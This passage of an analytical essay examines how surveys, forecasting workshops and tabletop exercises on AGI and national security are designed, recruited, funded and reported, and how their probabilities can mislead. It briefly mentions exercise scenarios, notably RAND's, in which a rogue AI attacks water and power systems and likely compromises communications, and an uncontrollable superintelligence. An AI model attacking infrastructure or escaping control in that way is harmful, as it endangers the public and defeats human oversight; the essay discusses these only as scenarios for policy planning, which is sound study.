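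Skipped questions can distort the average in the other direction. If 30 percent of a group would answer "40 percent" and the rest answer "80 percent", the average for the whole group is 68 percent. If those who would give the lower answer skip the question, the average rises to 80 percent.

There is some evidence that respondents imagine a different AI from the one a survey describes. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, robots can help in any home or factory in the world. Judging by their written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenario mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. A respondent who did the same in a military survey would be picturing an army with very good planning software and fairly ordinary drones.

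### What a 34 percent forecast refers to

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop about whether the US government will lead the development of very advanced AI. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part. The experts' past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and AI companies. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method in which participants discuss and revise their forecasts but don't have to agree.

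The organisers avoided the term AGI and asked about "AIR-10", an AI system that makes research on better AI algorithms ten times as fast. In principle, judges could test for it by comparing what research teams produce in one week with the system to what they produce in ten weeks without any AI from after 2022. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. If a company built AIR-10 by itself and the Pentagon got a copy afterwards, the answer would be "no".

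The workshop asked participants to assume that AIR-10 would first be developed in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build it. For someone who thinks the assumption has an even chance of being true, that implies a 17 percent chance that a government-led project will build AIR-10 first, in the United States and by that date. The organisers did not ask participants how likely the assumption was, so nobody can make this correction for the group. The workshop report's abstract gives the 34 percent figure without mentioning the assumption, although the executive summary does mention it.

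The range of 11 to 61 percent shows how far participants thought better information might move their answers, not how much they disagreed with one another. Each participant gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster who had all the available information, and the organisers averaged the ends of these ranges. Participants did also disagree, with the policy experts averaging 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent.

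The organisers also asked how likely the Pentagon or an intelligence agency was to control the project, meaning to make most of the decisions about developing and using the system. The average answer was 46 percent, but the question assumed that a government-led project had already succeeded.

| Forecast | What it assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A government-led project builds the first AIR-10 | AIR-10 is first developed in the US by the end of 2035 | 34% |
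| The military or an intelligence agency controls the project | The same, and the project is government-led | 46% |
| Both | AIR-10 is first developed in the US by the end of 2035 | About 16% |

The definitions allow this multiplication because a US government project that built the first AIR-10 by 2035 would also count as development in the United States. Multiplying the averages can still mislead if people who gave a high answer to one question also gave a high answer to the other. The policy experts did give higher answers to both questions (40 and 53 percent) than the forecasters (28 and 40 percent). But multiplying within each group and then combining the results also gives about 16 percent.

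If AIR-10 had an even chance of arriving in the United States by 2035, the probability of military or intelligence control would be about 8 percent. Quoting the 46 percent without its conditions would then overstate that probability almost sixfold. Even the 8 percent would be a poor guide to when armed forces will use such AI, since they could acquire a company's system after it was finished.

Several participants missed the second condition at first, so their early answers to the question about control were invalid. Someone whose estimates matched the group's averages but who made this mistake would have answered 16 percent instead of 46. The participants were experts and professional forecasters who had received the definitions in advance and could ask about them. People who fill in a long survey alone, as IST's respondents did, are probably at least as likely to miss a condition and less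 likely to discover the mistake.

The condition also left open when AIR-10 would arrive. Four participants argued that it might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a government-led project is 15 percent if AIR-10 arrives before 2030 and 45 percent if it arrives between 2030 and 2035. If one thinks the early date is twice as likely as the late one and the other thinks the reverse, they will answer 25 and 35 percent respectively. Their answers differ only because they disagree about the pace of AI, which the condition seemed to have settled.

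The information organisers show alongside a question may also affect the answers. Sarma and colleagues list anchoring, the pull of a number someone has just seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. In the workshop, participants saw data on 35 past American innovations. Government-led projects had produced 23 percent of the historical AI systems on the list and 78 percent of the megaprojects. A simple model that gave five such categories equal weight put the chance for AIR-10 at 59 percent. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of the data, but the changes were mostly small, and people's first forecasts still closely predicted their last ones.

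### A vote share reported as a probability

A dispute in late 2025 over the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel shows how a result's meaning can change between the question and the report. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

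Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote, for example, may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

| | First panellist | Second panellist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 0% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | 90% | Not applicable |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 10% | 26% |
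| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 26% | 26% |

The second panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of his colleagues to call it rapid. The first panellist's answer also depends on how she reads the question. Her expected share is 26 percent, which is the best answer under the institute's squared-error scoring, but the share she considers most likely is 10 percent. Few people would work this out during a survey.

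The institute accepted the point about wording and within weeks corrected its report to say that the average expert thought 23 percent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design because "rapid progress" has no objective test, and a later vote gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. That is a reasonable defense of asking about the vote, but correcting the report doesn't establish what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misunderstood the question, and others may also have given a probability instead of a share of the vote. The 23 percent is therefore weak evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

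Critics also complained that the slow scenario assumed too much progress for a lower limit. It has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots able to load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less still had to choose from the three scenarios. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse.

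The panel's 2026 question about AGI was clearer because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for an actual probability, though still one about the panel's opinion. The published summary contains a smaller error, which is that it defines AGI inconsistently. The main text requires a system to perform at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote requires it to beat the top human performance. Readers who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast a more capable system than it had.

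### What better questions cost

The most direct remedy is to ask how likely the premise is as well. For the question about a clear military lead, organisers would ask for the chance of AGI, the chance of a lead with it, the chance of a lead without it, and the overall chance of a lead. The first three determine the fourth, so if someone's first three answers give 24 percent but their overall answer is 60 percent, the organisers can ask what they meant.

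Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then made economic forecasts, both overall and for each scenario. The researchers looked for contradictions and let people revise their answers. The revisions barely changed the group results, which suggests that individual contradictions may partly cancel out. After the revisions, between 11 and 21 percent of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, were still mathematically inconsistent. Some of this inconsistency may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

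The extra questions also let the researchers separate disagreement about AI's pace from disagreement about its effects. In forecasts of US economic growth up to 2030, economists' differing views of what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16 percent of the total variation, while their differing views of AI's pace accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Pace could hardly have mattered much, because the median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent a year even with rapid progress, compared with 2.5 percent overall. Pace might matter far more among military experts, some of whom expect AGI to change everything, but nobody appears to have published the same calculation for them.

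This much detail is expensive. The survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours on average, and economists and AI experts received $100 an hour. Paying IST's 111 respondents for the same time at that rate would cost about $89,000, whereas IST paid less than $17,000. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, so the people who complete a demanding questionnaire may also be an unusual group.

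Defining AGI by what it can do, as the workshop's AIR-10 and the panel's 2026 definition do, makes it harder for respondents to imagine something weaker. But a precise definition may describe a test that nobody will ever run. For example, for a survey question about whether AI would triple the pace of AI progress, METR (2025) relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the economic value of different models.

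Answers can change with the wording even when a question defines its terms precisely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which random subsets received different versions of some questions. Researchers who were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, while those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The change from tasks to occupations may not explain the whole gap, because the questions about occupations began with particular jobs, such as surgeon, and only the version about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

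The same survey provides cleaner evidence on the effect of the answer format. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For AI that could do every task, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

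This affects how to read IST's result, because IST used the first format. Its respondents' median date for AGI was 2032, six years after the survey. If the other format had doubled that delay too, the median would have been 2038. But national security practitioners may react to the format differently from AI researchers, and neither format is known to be more accurate.

Asking about several levels of AI shows how much respondents think capability matters. In LEAP's survey on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. A single question about "advanced AI" would not have separated these scenarios. However, the number of questions grows quickly, because three levels of AI, five military outcomes and two dates require 30 answers.

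Organisers could also let respondents tick a box to reject the premise. This would reveal objections that are otherwise lost in the average, but tired respondents might use it to avoid hard questions. If 30 percent of IST's 111 respondents had ticked it and skipped the question, 78 answers would have remained. It would be better to ask those who tick the box to answer as if the premise were true, and to publish the results with and without their answers. None of the studies described here tested such a box, so its benefits are a guess.

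Random assignment to different wordings has much better support, since Grace and colleagues used it to find the effect of the answer format. It can't show which wording is right, but it can stop organisers from presenting an accident of wording as an expert consensus. The main drawback is that it needs many respondents. With 111 respondents split between two wordings, the share expecting AGI by 2032 would have to differ by about 19 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 2,778 respondents, about 4 points would be enough.

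## Who takes part and what they may say

The answers to even a carefully worded question depend on who is asked and how freely they can speak. Organisers of AGI exercises mostly invite people who already work on AI, and they rarely publish who said what.

### How RAND chose its players

For the four Robot Insurgency exercises, Smith and colleagues first looked for current and former officials whose current or most recent office did significant work on AI policy. They then extended the search to agencies with national security responsibilities that AGI might affect. Next they asked invitees to recommend others, and approached policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it, even if their latest job did not involve it. RAND's AI policy experts also suggested names. The team chose analysts from RAND, universities and other think tanks for their familiarity with AI and its effects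 on national security.

Adding security agencies widened the pool, but the other steps tend to favour people who think AI is important. An official who considers AGI science fiction is less likely to have taken a job in AI policy, to accept the invitation, or to be recommended by a colleague. In the invented example below, people who expect AGI by 2032 accept 60 percent of invitations and everyone else accepts 30 percent. Participants in the example recommend someone who shares their view three times in four.

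| Group | Share expecting AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|
| All officials in a department | 30 percent |
| Officials who work on AI | 50 percent |
| Those who accept an invitation | 67 percent |
| Colleagues they recommend | 58 percent |
| Recommended colleagues who accept | 74 percent |

The share more than doubles, even though nobody tried to exclude sceptics. But people can be interested in AI without fearing it. An official who wants the Pentagon to buy AI faster may be as keen to attend as one who worries about losing control of it. So this kind of recruitment probably favours people who expect rapid progress more reliably than it favours people who expect disaster.

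Smith and colleagues had good reason to want both technical experts and policymakers without technical training, since both might have to respond to a real crisis. But both groups consisted of people interested in AI. A real Principals Committee would be whoever held the offices at the time, including people who had never thought about AGI. They might take longer than RAND's players to accept that a rogue AI was responsible for an attack.

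### Seventeen officials among 50 players

RAND published how many people of each type took part in each run.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
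| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, or 34 percent. They filled all 11 places in the fourth run but only six of the 39 in the first three. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

Describing the results simply as what officials think would therefore be misleading. Findings common to all four runs best represent officials' views, because the fourth run had no analysts. For example, some players in every run wanted AI research to continue during the attack, so at least one current or former official must have agreed. But only one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised communications, and readers can't tell whether that was the group of 11 officials or the one with nine junior analysts.

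The table also combines current officials with former ones. The former officials generally had at least five years' experience in senior roles, so they knew how a president gets advice. But someone who left government several years ago may know much less about how the armed forces use AI now. The table also groups RAND's own analysts with outside analysts, so readers can't tell how many players worked for RAND, which ran the game.

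RAND's European exercises are better evidence of officials' views because Shamir and colleagues had senior officials play in all three sessions, 45 to 60 of them in total. RAND Europe developed the sessions with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose involvement may have made it easier for officials to attend. However, the sessions were about criminals misusing AI, so they provide little evidence of how officials expect AI to change military power.

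### Recruitment for the practitioner survey

IST's survey respondents were much more likely than RAND's players to have served in government (97 of 111 had). But 93 percent had also engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through IST's networks probably brought in too many people who consider AI an important policy issue.

In the survey report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, write that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample reduces random error without correcting a biased way of choosing people. If IST had picked its 111 respondents at random, the finding that 63 percent expected AGI by 2032 would have had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and with 1,000 respondents the margin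 would have been about 3 points. But if IST's networks lean towards people who expect AGI early, 1,000 people from those networks would lean the same way.

The people who did not finish the survey could also change the result. About 70 respondents expected AGI by 2032, but 239 of the 350 people invited did not complete the survey. If 40 percent of those 239 also expected AGI by 2032, the share among everyone invited would be 47 percent, no longer a majority. IST could test this by emailing them a single question about the date of AGI, which many might answer even if they had no time for 70 questions.

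Inviting people at random would not solve the problem by itself, because those invited still choose whether to answer. CSET did so in its 2020 survey of AI professionals, and only 4 percent responded.

### Permission to attend

The Pentagon also influences who can take part. In July 2025 it suspended participation in think tank events, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (2025). AlterNet's *'Unquestioning' worship* described lower-ranking staff who did not know whether they could still join think tanks' wargames and tabletop exercises.

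Secretary Pete Hegseth issued more detailed rules in a memo on 15 September 2025. They cover all events the US government does not organise, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the rules are broad enough for the department to refuse events that might bring bad publicity. A Pentagon spokesman said the vetting was meant to avoid supporting events that "run counter to the values of this administration". The memo also promised to engage with institutions that disagree with the department. In April 2026, The Washington Times (2026) still counted think tanks and leading universities among the affected institutions.

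RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercises over two months starting in spring 2025, so they had probably finished before the suspension. The Capitol roundtable took place three days after Hegseth's memo. IST ran its survey in 2026, but its report does not separate serving officials from former ones. If serving officers need permission and retired ones don't, organisers will tend to rely on retired officers, whose knowledge of how the armed forces adopt AI becomes more dated every year.

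### Who is missing

RAND, IST and the Capitol organisers published descriptions of their participants, and none mentions a Chinese official. RAND invited people from US departments, and everyone in IST's survey was based in the United States. This matters for any finding about what Beijing would do. For example, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to China for a crisis involving a rogue AI, but none included anyone who could say whether Chinese officials would use it.

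RAND says it invited people from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. It does not list the departments of Homeland Security or Energy, although the scenario involved attacks on water and power systems. The players did not have a firm grasp of which infrastructure needed defending, and started from Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. An official from that department might have known more. IST had better coverage, since its respondents included people who had held senior roles at Homeland Security and Energy.

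Staff of AI companies also seem to have been absent from Robot Insurgency, because RAND looked for outside analysts in universities and think tanks. The players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector and that the government might need the companies' help to analyse a rogue AI. Perhaps none of them knew how quickly a company could help. Girven says RAND's wider programme does include technologists and industry leaders.

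It is harder to tell whether procurement staff took part. IST sorted its respondents' expertise into technology, defense, diplomacy, intelligence, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a category for everything else. RAND's categories separate people by seniority. Either set of categories could include a few procurement officials, but neither organisation reports recruiting them as a group. In describing their participants, both organisations also emphasise senior people and policy roles over the junior soldiers and sailors who would operate the systems. Researchers surveyed West Point cadets about trusting AI, but that study was not about AGI. Exercises without these groups can still produce good arguments about how fast AI will improve, but they are less reliable on how long the armed forces would take to use it.

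### Secrets on both sides

Even when the right people attend, they may not be able to share what they know. Officials can't discuss secret programmes in an open workshop. A classified workshop lets them do so, but it excludes AI researchers who lack security clearances. Employees of AI companies can't discuss their employers' unreleased models and test results in either setting.

In the invented example below, public information suggests that AGI will arrive in 2032 and that armed forces will need eight years to put it to use. An official knows from a secret programme that armed forces would need only two years. A company researcher knows from unreleased results that AGI is likely by 2028.

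| Information used | AGI arrives | Years to field it | Military effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | 2032 | 8 | 2040 |
| Public information and the official's secret | 2032 | 2 | 2034 |
| Public information and the company's secret | 2028 | 8 | 2036 |
| All of it | 2028 | 2 | 2030 |

Neither the official nor the researcher can work out the last date alone, and they can't combine their information at an open workshop. Their secrets could also imply a later date, if the military programme was failing or the new model was disappointing. Readers of a workshop summary therefore can't assume that change will always come faster than the public discussion suggests.

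A survey partly avoids this problem, because respondents can let secret knowledge influence the dates they give without explaining their answers. But IST collected most of its answers on a commercial survey platform, and a cautious official might deliberately give the date that public information supports.

Predd and colleagues report in Two Moonshots that players suggested giving AI companies classified data. This would help the companies understand military problems, but officials would not learn what the companies had built. In the European exercises, governments had to rely on the developer's own, possibly biased, account of its model's risks. Players in those exercises suggested using public funding and government purchases as leverage to get more information from developers.

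### What readers lose when nobody is named

The Chatham House Rule bars revealing participants' affiliations as well as their names, so writing "a Navy official disagreed" in a report would break it. Chatham House, the London policy institute that wrote the rule, normally holds its own meetings on the record and uses the rule only occasionally.

The rule makes it easier to speak candidly about military AI. A serving officer can say, without appearing to criticize her commanders in public, that her service would take ten years to adopt a new system. An employee of an AI company can say, without alarming investors, that progress has slowed.

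But readers can't check whether the person who made a claim about cyberwar has ever worked in the field, and they can't see conflicts of interest. For instance, players in Two Moonshots often recommended looser energy rules for AI companies. Readers might judge that advice differently if it came from someone who worked for such a company. There is no evidence that it did, but the published summary doesn't identify who made it.

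Readers also cannot tell how many people took part more than once. Girven gives a total of more than 1,400 player hours in two-hour sessions, so players filled at least 700 places. If 100 regulars had each played four times and everyone else once, only about 400 people would have filled those places. Smith and colleagues report that different people took part in each Robot Insurgency run, but some of them may have played other RAND scenarios. The same person could also attend workshops run by several organisations, which would make the workshops' results look more independent than they are.

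When participants aren't named, readers can't hold them to their forecasts. Someone could predict AGI by 2027 at one workshop and by 2035 at the next, and nobody outside the room would know. Miles Brundage signed his forecast for the end of 2027, so readers can ask him to explain it if he is wrong.

It is unclear how much anonymity changes people's answers, but it may matter most when an honest answer would embarrass their employer. An officer might need anonymity to say that the Pentagon is slow, but not to give a date for AGI, while the reverse could be true of someone at an AI company. People may also make bolder forecasts when being wrong can't damage their reputation. Brundage's signed forecast is earlier than IST's anonymous median of 2032, which shows only that signing does not make everyone cautious.

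Sixteen of IST's respondents gave their answers in an interview, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that they may have felt pressure to give socially acceptable ones. IST could compare them with the 95 who filled in the form themselves, but the share expecting AGI by 2032 would have to differ by about 26 percentage points between the groups before chance became an unlikely explanation. The interviewed respondents might also differ in other ways. Organisers could test more fairly whether being named changes people's forecasts by telling a random half of respondents that their forecasts would appear under their names. Some would probably refuse, so the organisers would have to count refusals as well as compare the forecast dates.

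### Publishing more without naming anyone

Organisers could give each participant a code for a broad type, such as serving procurement official, former principal or company researcher, and then report how many people of each type supported a recommendation. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, and the types would have to be broad enough to protect them. The first Robot Insurgency run had only one principal, so anyone who knew the guest list could have identified "the principal" in a summary. Combining all four runs would be much safer, because there would be seven principals and ten government staff.

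If participants kept the same code from one event to the next, organisers could also publish how many had attended before. The Federation of American Scientists has already disclosed more than the Chatham House Rule strictly allows by naming two members of Congress and institutions such as RAND among those at the Capitol roundtable, presumably with their permission.

With codes, organisers could also score private forecasts and later publish the average error for each type of participant. Even under its promise of confidentiality, IST could keep a private record of who answered and later check whose expectations proved accurate.

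Organisers could reach people who would never volunteer for an event about AGI by running an exercise with an entire class at a war college or on a training course for procurement staff. The students would still differ from the wider armed forces, but none would have joined the class because of an interest in AGI. Organisers could then compare their views with those of the groups usually invited.

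Pairing an open session with a classified one could help with secrecy. Officials with clearances would first answer questions alongside AI researchers in the open session, then receive a classified briefing and answer the same questions again. The government might publish only the change in the median estimate, for example that the expected fielding delay had fallen from eight years to five. Because the same people would answer both times, a difference in who attended could not explain the change. Researchers from AI companies could join the second session if they had clearances and their employers let them discuss unreleased results.

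Even a single published number could reveal too much. If the expected delay fell sharply, China might infer that a secret programme was working. The government could withhold the number and use it only for its own planning. It would also have to commit in advance to a rule for when to publish. If it released only reassuring results, outsiders could draw conclusions whenever it published nothing, and the published results would give a false picture of how ready the armed forces were.

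## Where the published results agree and where they split

The table compares the results of nine exercises published since 2023, though readers may not be able to find out who said what at them. It leaves out the 2023 Washington workshop on uncrewed weapons, which has no public summary, and RAND's economic games, which weren't about military power. "Not asked" means the topic or scenario excluded the question. "Not published" means participants may have discussed the question, but the published results don't include an answer.

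| Exercise | When will AGI arrive? | Would the first country's lead last? | Main obstacle to military use | Race or cooperate with China? | Preferred government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore workshop, 2024 | Not published | Doubtful | Unreliable models, limited data, too few skilled people | Compete, together with allies | Monitor AI, regulate early |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Not asked | Organisers assumed so for ASI, some participants disagreed | Institutional inertia | Cooperate, despite deep distrust | Monitor capabilities, report incidents, write emergency plans |
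| CSET workshop, 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not asked | Not asked | Prepare for automated AI research |
| Capitol roundtable, 2025 | Estimates varied widely | Doubtful | Unreliable, poorly understood systems | Compete, but not in a simple race | Test AI, share information, plan for crises |
| Two Moonshots, 2025 | Not asked | Split | Not asked | Split | Check claims about AGI, agree terms with companies |
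| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Depends on who attacked | Trace attacks faster, plan shutdowns |
| Viral Uplift, 2026 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not published | Improve disease surveillance |
| European cyber exercises, 2026 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Agree crisis thresholds in advance |
| Practitioner survey, 2026 | Median 2032 | Not published | Untrained staff, scattered data, slow procurement | 61 percent want arms control for AI weapons | Test and evaluate AI |

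All nine exercises produced a preferred action, but only the practitioner survey gave a date for AGI. It is therefore much easier to find agreement on what governments should do than on the pace of change, partly because organisers asked about government action far more often.

### What most groups recommend

Most groups wanted governments to start preparing even though nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Participants at the Capitol broadly agreed that the uncertainty was a reason to plan early. In Ottawa, participants thought many protective measures would help however AI developed. But several organisers started from this view. The Federation of American Scientists held its roundtable partly to identify no-regrets actions. Mitre and Predd write that RAND's programme accepts AGI as a technically credible possibility, because assuming otherwise would be an unacceptable risk. People who thought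 preparation was pointless also had little reason to attend, although participants were free to object.

Several groups also wanted the government to be able to test AI for itself. In the practitioner survey, about three quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk, a larger share than for any other measure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the figure as 79 percent in one place and 74 percent in another. Some respondents complained that without its own tests, the government has to take companies' claims on trust.

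The same recommendation can serve different purposes, though. Survey respondents wanted to know whether a system works before the armed forces rely on it, while players in Two Moonshots wanted to know whether a company, or China, had really built AGI. An engineer with access to the system can answer the first question, but the government would need spies to learn about a secret Chinese project. A government could fund one kind of testing generously and still be unable to do the other.

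Information-sharing with AI companies was another common request. The Capitol organisers proposed secure channels through which companies could report incidents without fear of unclear or punitive responses. Ottawa participants suggested protecting whistleblowers and designating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that the laboratories could share security information. Players in Two Moonshots wanted a framework for dealing with companies as AI became more powerful. Some survey respondents, however, feared that officials who lack expertise already depend too much on what companies tell them. More information from companies could increase that dependence unless the government can check what it receives.

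Contingency plans came up in most of the exercises, but their contents were very different. The Capitol organisers suggested a coordination centre modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. In Ottawa, the group discussing an uncontrollable ASI wanted stockpiles, isolated computer networks and "citizen defence brigades". Many such plans need a trigger, but the practitioners were split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical.

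### Disagreements that remain

The groups mean different things by AGI. An advance paper for the Capitol roundtable defined it as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at the level of a skilled person. The practitioner survey defined it as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Someone could expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2035 without contradiction.

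Even under a single definition, people disagree about when AGI will arrive. The survey's median estimate was 2032, but one in five respondents expected it after 2035. Some participants at the Capitol warned against basing policy on any single estimate, because earlier forecasts had often been wrong.

Part of the disagreement about whether a lead would last comes from confusing a lead in AI models with a lead in using them. Buchanan and colleagues report that a country or company with the best model can't count on staying ahead, because open-source models keep improving. At the Capitol, participants suggested that countries that adopt AI early might build up advantages in research and decision-making over time. Both could be true, since a country might lose its lead in models within a year but keep its lead in using them for ten. This distinction doesn't settle whether being first to AGI would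 itself bring a lasting advantage, which players in Two Moonshots disagreed about.

Acceptable risk is harder to compare, because only the practitioner survey asked for numbers. Its respondents' answers ranged from less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe to 20 percent or more. The Ottawa group that discussed uncontrollable ASI concluded that no benefit could justify risking humanity's future. In Two Moonshots, players disagreed about whether to give up part of America's advantage for safety.

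Attitudes to China are also more complicated than a choice between racing and cooperating. In the practitioner survey, 61 percent supported arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons and 10 percent opposed them, but only 44 percent thought international coordination was effective against catastrophic AI risk. So at least 17 percent of respondents supported agreements without thinking international coordination was effective. They may have thought that a weak agreement is better than none, or that weapons are easier to limit than AI in general.

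In Ottawa, one group discussed a future in which only China had ASI. Some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody identified a benefit. Still, they proposed mainly diplomatic responses, because they thought confronting a country with ASI would probably fail. So they might have preferred a race if they had thought their side could win.

The Capitol organisers distinguish conflict over AI, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres, from conflict caused by using AI, such as a military system misreading an exercise as an attack. A government can race to build better AI while agreeing with its rival to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Asking people whether they favour "racing" or "cooperation" misses the possibility of doing both.

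### Did views change between 2024 and 2026?

Some evidence suggests that people came to expect AGI sooner. Several people at the Capitol said that experts' forecasts had shortened over time, and several survey respondents said their own had shortened in recent months. But the Livermore summary gives no date for AGI to compare with the survey's 2032, and none of the nine exercises questioned the same people twice. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, did question the same people more than once, and both its experts and its superforecasters slightly raised their estimates of how important AI would be by 2040.

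Some of the later events also focused more on AGI. The Livermore workshop was about AI in general, while the Capitol roundtable and Two Moonshots were about AGI, and three of the five Ottawa scenarios involved ASI. This shows what organisers and funders thought worth discussing, but not necessarily what officials had come to believe.

Views on the obstacles to military use of AI barely changed between 2024 and 2026. In January 2024, the Livermore panel on Russia and China said that both countries and the United States lacked skilled people and struggled to integrate AI, and that all three militaries had too little usable data. In 2026, practitioners also complained about skills and data in the US armed forces. Because AI had improved greatly in between, this is modest evidence that better AI does not remove these obstacles by itself, though neither group had seen AGI. If China still has the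 same problems, they may slow China and the United States without changing the balance between them.

### Shared funders, experts and reading

When several organisations reach the same conclusion, readers become more confident in it. Girven describes RAND's reports as adding to "a growing body of evidence". How much each new report adds depends on how independent it is of the others.

Some of these projects share funders. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the Capitol roundtable and supported the practitioner survey. CNAS, the Washington think tank, receives money for its AI security project from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Under that name, it also funded the Forecasting Research Institute's project with AI sceptics and worried experts, and gave seed money to the forecasting platform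 that RAND later ran. Two of the practitioner survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. RAND's AGI programme uses operating income and philanthropic gifts, according to Kreps and colleagues, but the programme's funding statement describes the work as "independently initiated".

| Work | Support | Statement on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Capitol roundtable | Future of Life Institute | The views are the authors' and not necessarily those of funders or participants |
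| Practitioner survey | Future of Life Institute | The authors alone are responsible, and supporters do not determine the conclusions |
| RAND exercises | Operating income and gifts | Reports undergo peer review and do not necessarily reflect sponsors' opinions |
| Ottawa workshop | CIGI, which has received money from the Canadian and Ontario governments and its founder, Jim Balsillie | The opinions are the authors' and not necessarily CIGI's |
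| Livermore workshop | US government laboratory | The views are not necessarily those of the government or the laboratory's operator |

These statements identify who is responsible for the conclusions, but a funder can still influence what people discuss by choosing which projects to support.

The Future of Life Institute has its own position on one of the disputed questions. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, its policy director, Brakel (2024), argued that cooperating with China would serve American interests much better than an adversarial strategy. The Capitol panel's caution about a race and the survey's support for arms control both fit that position. Other survey results suit the institute less well. A majority of respondents put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1 percent, and respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the safeguards. There is no public evidence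 that the institute changed any result.

A subtler problem is counting the same support twice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that different communities are converging on red lines for AI, and cite the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence as part of their evidence. The Future of Life Institute both organised that statement and supported the survey.

The same experts also appear in several places. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, is thanked in the survey report and wrote an advance paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable on AI and biology. RAND experts attended the Capitol roundtable. Stephen Clare co-wrote the report by Shamir and colleagues on the European exercises, and an earlier CIGI paper lists a co-author of the same name, apparently the same person. That paper's lead author, Duncan Cass-Beggs, also co-wrote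 the Ottawa report.

Shared reading may matter more than shared funding. The Capitol papers and the Ottawa report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, share at least eight sources. These include Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *The Manhattan Trap*, METR's research on the length of tasks AI can complete, RAND's work on five national security problems, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

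Both reports also cite the same article by Helen Toner, the lead author of CSET's workshop report, as evidence that forecasters now expect AGI sooner. The article appeared on 1 April 2025, six days after the Ottawa workshop, so it could have influenced the report on that workshop but not the participants.

The practitioner survey isn't fully independent of the earlier exercises either, because IST drew on tabletop exercises, crisis simulations and conferences when it wrote the questions. If those events didn't cover how long a lead in AI would last, the survey could easily have left it out too.

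### Six reports, or fewer than two?

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this overlap matters. If *n* reports are equally reliable and the correlation between any two reports' errors is *r*, together they carry as much weight as this many independent reports:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

It follows from the earlier rule for averaging forecasts, and gives the number of independent reports whose average would have the same error variance.

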